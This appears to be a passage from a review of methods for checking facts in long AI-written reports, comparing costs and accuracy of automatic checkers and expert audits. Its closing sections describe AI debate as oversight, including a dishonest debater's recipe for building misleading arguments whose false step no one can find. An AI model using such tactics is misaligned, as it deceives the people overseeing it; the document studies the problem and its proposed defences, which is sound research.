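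Results from checking only selected claims don't describe the whole report. In the researchers' main test set, 27% of the claims lacked support, not counting the errors they had planted, but the rate among all the claims in those reports may be much lower. Nobody checked the claims that weren't selected, so the number of errors missed is unknown. Checking a small random sample of those claims would give a rough estimate.

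### Checking several claims together

The automatic checker that Huang and colleagues built costs $1.16 per claim, using GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. Almost all of the cost is for reading, because the checker takes in about 517,000 tokens of reports and search results for each claim and writes fewer than 19,000. Related claims often need the same documents, so the researchers also had it check claims in groups.

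| Claims checked together | Cost per claim | Cost of a 200-claim report | Accuracy | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | $232 | 83.4% | 21–25% |
| 5 | $0.30 | $60 | 77.9% | 35–39% |
| 10 | $0.21 | $42 | 76.3% | 39–44% |

The last column is an estimate from the published precision and recall. Grouping claims by ten saves 82% but almost doubles the share of errors that get through, which is a serious drawback if the purpose of the check is to find them. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from grouping as minor. However, the checker accepts true claims about as often as before, so nearly all of the seven-point loss comes from accepting claims it should have rejected.

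Paying more doesn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-Researcher, a rival system, cost $0.18 a claim and was right 69.1% of the time. With a larger search budget, it cost $0.28 a claim and was right 68.3% of the time.

### Checking the whole answer in one pass

*VeriFastScore* saves time by extracting and checking claims in a single step. For an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, the older VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more calls to check them. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then gives all the results and the full answer to a small model, which lists the claims and their verdicts together.

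The average time per answer fell from about 104 seconds to 23. The paper reports a speedup of 6.6 times, though dividing these averages gives 4.5, perhaps because the larger figure averages the speedups of individual answers. Search fees fell from 1.7 cents to 1.1 cents. Running the model costs extra, but the total is still far below the $4 it costs to have people check a biography.

*VeriFastScore* is faster than VeriScore, the method it imitates, but the two often disagree. It gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different one on 17.6%, and left out 15%. Its scores had a correlation with VeriScore's of 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for 12 models, so it is better at ranking models than at judging one answer. VeriScore also makes mistakes, so *VeriFastScore* may be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

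One of the researchers also checked 401 of the new method's verdicts by hand against the search results. About 8.5% were wrong, and roughly three-quarters of those accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. VeriFastScore left out claims in 6 of the 21 answers. In three of those, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

The team also tried to train a model to predict the score directly, without listing any claims. It reached 75% accuracy on the training data but only 45% on new answers, and they gave up on it. An automatic overall score would have been the cheapest option, but the model seems to have needed to write out the claims in this case.

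Running VeriScore's steps in parallel, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did, also shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of checks to pay for.

### What it costs to find an error

A cheap check that finds nothing is a waste of money, so the cost per answer can mislead. A better measure is

cost per error found = cost per answer ÷ (errors per answer × share of errors found)

The cost of finding each error depends mostly on how many errors there are. A ChatGPT biography from 2023 had about 11 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, so at $4 per biography, finding them all cost about 36 cents per unsupported claim. If a newer model makes one false claim in every ten biographies, finding it costs $40 at the same rate.

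False alarms also cost money, because someone has to look into them. Take a 200-claim report with 40 unsupported claims, and suppose an expert reviews every claim that the automatic checker of Huang and colleagues rejects, at $12.70 each:

| | One claim at a time | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims rejected | 31 | 24 |
| Good claims rejected | 19 | 18 |
| Automatic check | $232 | $42 |
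| Expert review | $635 | $533 |
| Total per error found | $28 | $24 |

Without the expert, grouping appears to cost less than a quarter as much per error, at $1.75 instead of about $7.50. With the expert, most of that advantage disappears. The slower check finds seven more errors for an extra $292, or about $42 each, which could be well worth paying in medicine or engineering. The calculation optimistically assumes that the expert is always right.

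Human raters may well find errors more cheaply by scoring a whole answer than by checking each claim. OpenAI's labelers found 27% of planted flaws when they judged whole summaries, and Krishna and colleagues' raters found at least 86% of planted errors when they judged single clauses. At those rates, if each summary has one error and the rater has already read the source, finding an error costs about $2 with overall scores and $5 to $7 with clause verdicts. But a rater giving overall scores would miss almost three-quarters of the errors. Seven raters who each had an independent 27% chance of noticing an error would find 89% of errors, for $3.70 per summary. In practice, raters tend to miss the same plausible mistakes, so seven would find less than 89%.

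These figures are only a rough guide, because the two sets of planted errors weren't equally hard to find, and OpenAI's labelers may have cost much more than 53 cents a summary. A fair comparison would time two groups of raters on the same answers, one using each method, and record the errors they found and the correct claims they rejected. It would also time the reading separately, since reading can take longer than either kind of rating.

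## Checking claims in expert-level answers

In the most careful test so far, Huang and colleagues had specialists check claims in research reports on their own fields. The specialists were right about only 60.8% of the claims whose correct verdicts the researchers knew, but reached 90.9% after reviewing the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers. The researchers didn't have anyone judge a whole report, and nobody else appears to have counted how many errors experts find in such reports when they check each claim and when they rate the whole.

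### Why research reports are harder to check

Checking a date in a biography usually takes one line from one page, but checking a sentence in a research report may take several sources, plus some knowledge that none of them states. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from answers that experts checked. Software that compared the two sentences with their sources rejected both. The first sentence listed gas in the fetus and "Deuel's halo sign" as radiological signs of fetal death, and a different source confirmed each sign. The second recommended baking soda or calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water. Its source mentioned baking soda and alkalis in general, and the expert accepted the sentence, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

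Sources can also conflict. Huang and colleagues examined the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase in serious acute events, while newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. In their test, Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. A checker who finds a supporting paper therefore still has to look for contradicting ones, and it's hard to know when to stop.

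Some sentences draw a conclusion from everything before them. One report compared ways of scheduling construction projects and called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for changing conditions. No single paper could settle that claim, and the specialist marked it inconclusive because recent reviews were favorable but included few direct comparisons with other methods.

Before the main test, Huang and colleagues tried checking some reports themselves. A single difficult claim could take hours, and a report could contain hundreds of claims. Small differences in expertise mattered too. Someone who worked on training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, another part of the same field. Adding a second checker helped less than expected because people slightly outside their specialty often deferred to the first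 checker, which raises agreement between checkers without making their verdicts more accurate.

### Specialists working alone

For the main test, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. For each student, three AI research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote two reports each, and the student chose the one from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, three per student, so there were probably only five students. They knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

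Here are three of the errors that the researchers planted in sentences from the reports:

| Kind of error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Credits one finding about antibiotic resistance to a 2025 study and another to a 2012 study | Swaps the two studies |
| Wrong number | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 bacterial cells |
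| Overgeneralization | Perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and motivation and age also mattered | Perseverance was the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age |

All three altered sentences sound plausible. A specialist can know the subject well without remembering which of two papers made a particular point, so catching such an error usually requires opening the paper.

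The test set had 143 hidden claims, of which 120 contained planted errors and 23 were supported. Working alone, the specialists were right about 87 of the 143 (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

### What the 60.8% means

Rejecting all 143 hidden claims without reading them would have scored 84%, but the same approach would be useless on an ordinary report, where most claims are supported. The shares of false claims the specialists accepted and true claims they rejected are more useful. Huang and colleagues don't publish these shares separately, but the totals limit what they could be.

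The limits depend on the scoring rule. The specialists could label a claim "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". When scoring AI checkers, Huang and colleagues merge the last two labels into "unsupported". They don't say whether they did the same for the specialists, but they probably did, because they sort the known-answer claims into only two groups, supported and unsupported.

If it does, each of the 56 wrong verdicts either accepted a planted error or rejected a true claim. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the wrong verdicts accepted a planted error, and at most all 56 did:

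lowest share of errors missed = 33 ÷ 120 ≈ 28%

highest share of errors missed = 56 ÷ 120 ≈ 47%

If the researchers instead required the exact label, some of the 56 mistakes could be planted errors that a specialist marked "inconclusive" rather than "contradictory". In those cases the specialist would have noticed a problem, so the true miss rate would be lower.

Specialists may well be right more often about ordinary claims. Suppose they judged 21 of the 23 true claims correctly, which would mean they caught 66 of the 120 planted errors, or 55%. Among the test claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. With that mix, the same specialists would be right about

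0.73 × 0.91 + 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 81%

of claims, while still missing almost half of the errors. So the 60.8% probably understates their accuracy on real reports, but it doesn't exaggerate how hard the errors were to find.

In the planted-error test by Krishna and colleagues, people who checked clauses against a story missed at most 14% of the errors. The lowest estimate of the specialists' miss rate is twice that. The story raters had one source that contained every answer, while the specialists had to search the research literature for theirs. The planted errors also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the expert-level material alone.

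### Reviewing an AI checker's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists review the work of AI checkers, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI checker judges the claims and gives its evidence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current one, a specialist compares the reasons for both and keeps or changes the verdict.
3. The researchers score the AI checker against the revised verdicts.
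4. A stronger AI checker challenges the revised verdicts, and the process repeats.

The first checker was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own program. The specialists didn't know how good each checker was, and were told in their instructions that both they and the AI had made mistakes.

| Whose verdicts the specialists reviewed | Known-answer claims right, out of 143 | Accuracy |
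|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 87 | 60.8% |
| SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 | 80.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 | 85.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 | 90.9% |

The specialists clearly got better at finding errors. At the start they had caught at most 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 73%. At the end they had caught at least 107, or 89%, because only 13 mistakes remained across all the claims. It's less clear how well they judged the true claims. All 13 mistakes could be true claims that they rejected, which would be more than half of the 23 true claims.

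The first round shows how the improvement came about. These are shares of the hidden claims, not of the specialists:

| Specialist alone | AI checker | Specialist after review | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

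The specialists changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where only the AI, SmolAgents, was right, and held firm in 19 of the 23 where only they were right. SmolAgents alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%, so the specialists did better with its help than either did alone. But they corrected none of the 16 mistakes they shared with it. Specialists are asked to take a second look only where the verdicts differ, so a shared mistake remains until a better checker disagrees with it.

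The study had no comparison group that rechecked its own doubtful claims without AI, so some of the rise from 60.8% to 80.4% may come from spending more time on the claims. Practice may also explain part of the later gains, since the strongest checker came last, when the specialists already knew the reports well.

Reviewing every disagreement may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the specialists had reviewed only a random share of the disagreements in each round. Final accuracy was 89.5% when they reviewed three-quarters of the disagreements and 76.2% when they reviewed one-quarter. Requiring an AI reviewer to agree before changing a verdict made little difference. It raised second-round accuracy from about 86% to 88% and lowered final accuracy from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one claim.

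AI checkers could also review each other's verdicts. In every pairing, the verdicts after review were more accurate than the original ones. Swapping the two checkers' roles made little difference, which suggests that the evidence they had found mattered more than which one was the reviewer.

### Why searching short snippets fails

Huang and colleagues also ran automatic checkers on all 621 claims in the test set, including the hidden ones. SAFE, VeriScore, Factcheck-GPT and FIRE check atomic claims, and the researchers combined their verdicts into one per sentence. GPT-Researcher and DeepFact-Eval judge each sentence directly. The last column is estimated from the published precision and recall, assuming that about 60% of the test claims were supported, as those figures imply.

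| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 22% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 37% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 19% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 39% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 74% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 19% |

(SmolAgents scored 68.8%. Its published precision and recall don't fit the other rows, perhaps because they describe its rejections instead of its acceptances.)

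A program that accepted every claim would score about 60%, slightly more than the best of the four claim-splitting checkers. SAFE and VeriScore caught about four in five unsupported claims, as many as DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1. But they also rejected about 60% of the supported claims, so a specialist reviewing their rejections would spend a lot of time on claims that were supported.

The main problem is that these checkers read snippets, the few lines of text that a search returns for each page. If the evidence for a claim is a number in a results table or a condition in the methods section, the snippets probably won't include it, and the checker will reject the claim as unsupported. GPT-Researcher instead accepts a passage on the right topic as support even if it doesn't back the specific claim, so it misses most errors.

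DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report to interpret the claim, then writes up to five search queries. It summarizes the documents it finds, then queries each document with follow-up questions to recover details the summary left out. For the wrong number in the example above, a useful follow-up question would be how many resistance genes the study found per bacterial cell. If the evidence is still insufficient, DeepFact-Eval can search once more before giving a verdict.

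It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from splitting sentences into claims. DeepFact-Eval differs from the four older checkers in several ways at once, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whole documents with split claims. Their rule for combining verdicts also hurts the claim-splitting checkers, because a sentence passes only if none of its parts fails. If a sentence contains four true claims and a checker accepts each with a probability of 80%, the sentence passes only

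0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of the time, which is about what SAFE managed. The checker could be fairly good at judging single claims and still look terrible at judging sentences.

The test also favours DeepFact-Eval. The specialists read its evidence in two of the three review rounds before setting the final verdicts, and where its arguments persuaded them, they adopted its answer as the correct one. This doesn't affect the claims with known answers, but those make up less than a quarter of the test set. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 23.3) when the researchers repeatedly resampled the reports. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of reports but not for any bias in the verdicts.

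Splitting sentences into separate claims might even have prevented one of DeepFact-Eval's published mistakes. DeepFact-Eval accepted a sentence saying that a research team had used several "multi-hop" sets of test questions, meaning that each question requires combining several facts. It correctly confirmed that the team had used the sets, but missed that one of them, Natural Questions, isn't multi-hop. A separate claim about each set would have made the error harder to overlook.

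DeepFact-Eval made another mistake that would be difficult to avoid with either approach. A report claimed that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and the paper it cited described their work that way. DeepFact-Eval checked the cited paper but not the earlier work it described. A person who checked the earlier work found that the researchers had used existing models instead.

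### When the expert's verdict is the standard

Most studies of expert-level answers include no claims whose truth is already known, so they treat the experts' verdicts as correct. The largest early example is *ExpertQA*, for which Malaviya and colleagues recruited 484 people from 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The experts wrote questions from their own work, six systems based on GPT-4 or Bing Chat answered them, and the experts checked the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence.

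The experts called just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". Including those rated "probably correct" brought the share above 85% in many fields. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that experts were cautious because it's hard to be confident about a claim in a short time. The citations did worse, with about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacking complete support from their sources. The experts considered the source less than fully reliable for about 51% of medical claims. When GPT-4 answered without searching, it cited plausible websites, but over 60% of the time the page didn't match the claim.

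Malaviya and colleagues then tested FActScore's method on these sentences, using Google searches for evidence. It agreed with the experts on about 84% of them, mainly because it accepted nearly every sentence and the experts considered nearly all of them correct. Its F1 was 0.915 for sentences the experts considered correct and only 0.119 for the rest. These figures imply that, out of every 100 sentences, the method correctly rejected about one and gave the wrong verdict on about 15.

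Some of the experts' verdicts may be unreliable, though. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 *ExpertQA* sentences, half labelled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect", and its verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no factual claim, such as one suggesting that the user narrow down a question. The researchers gave a random 30 of the other 76 to new experts, who saw neither verdict. The new experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. For example, the original expert had accepted that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk", but many such databases do save copies to disk.

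If that rate held for all 76 disagreements, about 71 of the 200 original labels would be wrong. The error rate in the full dataset is probably lower, because this sample contained a far larger share of "definitely incorrect" labels. The new experts could use search engines and language models, which might have led them to the same evidence, and the same mistakes, as DeepFact-Eval. *ExpertQA* doesn't record the original experts' reasons, so some disputes have no clear answer.

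Rechecking only the disagreements also makes a checker look better. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with verdicts and supporting abstracts, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of 188 labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed the 29 disagreements and estimated its real accuracy at 94.7%. In 12 cases, the abstract didn't support the original label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" was labeled as supported, although the abstract had only ruled out a clear link for common variants. But the estimate could hardly go down, because nobody rechecked the 159 cases in which DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, and any mistakes they shared still count as correct.

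Experts disagree even more about claims that contain vague words. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts check claims in AI-written news reporting, and their chance-corrected agreement on the test set was only 0.39. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts can reasonably differ on whether the same statements add up to "most". Senior experts settled the final verdicts, and an AI judge matched these with an average F1 of 0.69 over the two possible verdicts. With human agreement this low, it's difficult to say how much of the AI's disagreement with the final verdicts is error.

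Other studies avoid the disagreement by using one expert per claim. *M2-Verify* (2026) did this for scientific and medical claims about figures in papers, then compared the results with an audited set of 1,295 claims. Rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.943 for general science and 0.899 for medicine. This is good evidence that single experts are enough for rankings, but rankings can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, as happened with FActScore's automatic checkers.

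### Studies that use both methods on reports

Several evaluations of research reports now combine whole-report judgements with claim checks, usually for different purposes. In *DEER* (2025), a language model judges report quality using 101 fixed criteria and guidance from subject experts, while a separate component checks cited and uncited claims. This design is based on the assumption that checking claims is the right way to find factual errors, and it doesn't test whether a whole-report judge would find them.

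Fan and colleagues come closer to comparing the two methods, because they publish both kinds of score for the same reports. Four systems each answered 100 questions. A language model rated each report's overall quality from 0 to 4 and judged whether each cited source supported the claim attached to it.

| System | Overall quality | Claim-source pairs with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.54 | 69% |
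| OpenAI | 3.28 | 71% |
| Perplexity | 3.07 | 56% |
| Gemini | 2.93 | 55% |

Both scores put Qwen and OpenAI ahead of the other two. With only four systems this could easily be chance, and the quality score covers clarity and insight as well as substance. It also hides a lot. Qwen's reports got 3.54 out of 4 even though almost a third of the claim-source pairs lacked full support, and nobody reading that score would guess it. (Qwen may have had an advantage, because several of the researchers work for Alibaba, its developer, and they tuned the judge's instructions on Qwen's reports.)

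The language model's scores differed from the average of three experts by 0.72 points on the four-point quality range (18% of the range) and by 0.29 points on the two-point range for source support (about 15%). The claim-level support scores therefore matched the experts only slightly better than the quality scores did.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares automatic scores with experts' choices between whole long scientific answers. It examines whether a benchmark that matches people's preferences about systems overall also matches them on single answers, and how the annotators' expertise affects the result. The researchers recommend reporting that expertise more carefully. As in other preference studies, the choices can't show whether claim-by-claim checking or whole-answer rating finds more errors.

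A judge can also use claim checks to choose between whole answers. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fact-checking tool, the model picked the more accurate of two long answers 81% of the time, up from 63% without the tool. Longer instructions alone raised its accuracy to 78%, and adding the tool to those instructions raised it by only two more points. These were general factual questions, and the tool might help more, or fail more often, on material that is harder to look up.

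### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Every error discussed so far is one that a patient enough checker could find. Barnes and Christiano described a harder case in *Debate update* (2020), in which an argument is wrong but nobody can show which step is wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters defend different answers. Each breaks its answer into smaller claims, the debate moves to one disputed claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. This is a form of claim-level checking in which an opponent chooses what to check, and it relies on an honest debater being able to find the false step.

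In experiments with people playing both sides on physics questions, the honest debater often couldn't. A dishonest debater could build an argument like this:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Choose a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and implies the answer.
4. Repeat for the smaller claim.

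After enough repetitions, the argument contains several false steps, but each looked reasonable when the debater chose it, and the debater may not know which ones are false.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a very large number. A mathematical test proves that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but saying which would require information about the factors that the honest debater doesn't have. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one, but the dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

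Checking a sample of steps tends to miss rare errors. If a conclusion depends on 60 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. Usually, the judge couldn't tell this argument from an honest one with 60 true steps. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least ten steps are false, checking ten at random would find a false step in a wrong argument about 86% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for a single flaw or robust enough to fail only when it has many.

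Honest debaters have trouble too. In two examples that the researchers had worked out less than halfway, the honest debater's argument already had about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with that debater, a level of precision people rarely reach.

This is less of a threat to a typical research report than to a debate. Most claims in a report have their own sources, so one false claim doesn't invalidate the rest. The danger is greater for a conclusion that depends on a long chain of claims, such as a cost forecast built on dozens of assumptions. The DeepFact test can't show how experts would handle such a chain, because each planted error was in a single sentence and the researchers had confirmed that it was wrong.

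An expert's overall judgement is also worth keeping. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An engineer may see that a forecast is far too low before finding the bad assumption. Their debate rules allow a similar overall comparison. When the claims in an argument are all true but misleading together, the debaters can argue about which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed.

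### Proposed solutions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the task itself requires, while the judge does far less work than either debater. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so the method can't be used for conclusions that nobody can support with such an argument of manageable length.

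*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which one AI, the prover, still breaks its answer into claims, but its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. Instead, the estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

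In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. To win, the prover, which built the obscure argument, would then have to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, and it can't do that reliably without knowing more about the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing.

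The price is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose a true conclusion needs all of 100 independent steps, and the estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a probability of only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and the prover would have to show that 99% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, which means that small changes to the probabilities of its claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. They consider this reasonable because human judgements are imprecise anyway, and an argument that fails when each judgement is off by one point deserves suspicion. An honest prover needs only one stable way to split up its answer, but for some questions every practical way may be unstable.

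These results are theorems about idealized debaters. An early version had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects by changing the definition of stability. Nobody appears to have tested the method on real research reports, where someone would also have to decide which claims a conclusion depends on and how strongly.
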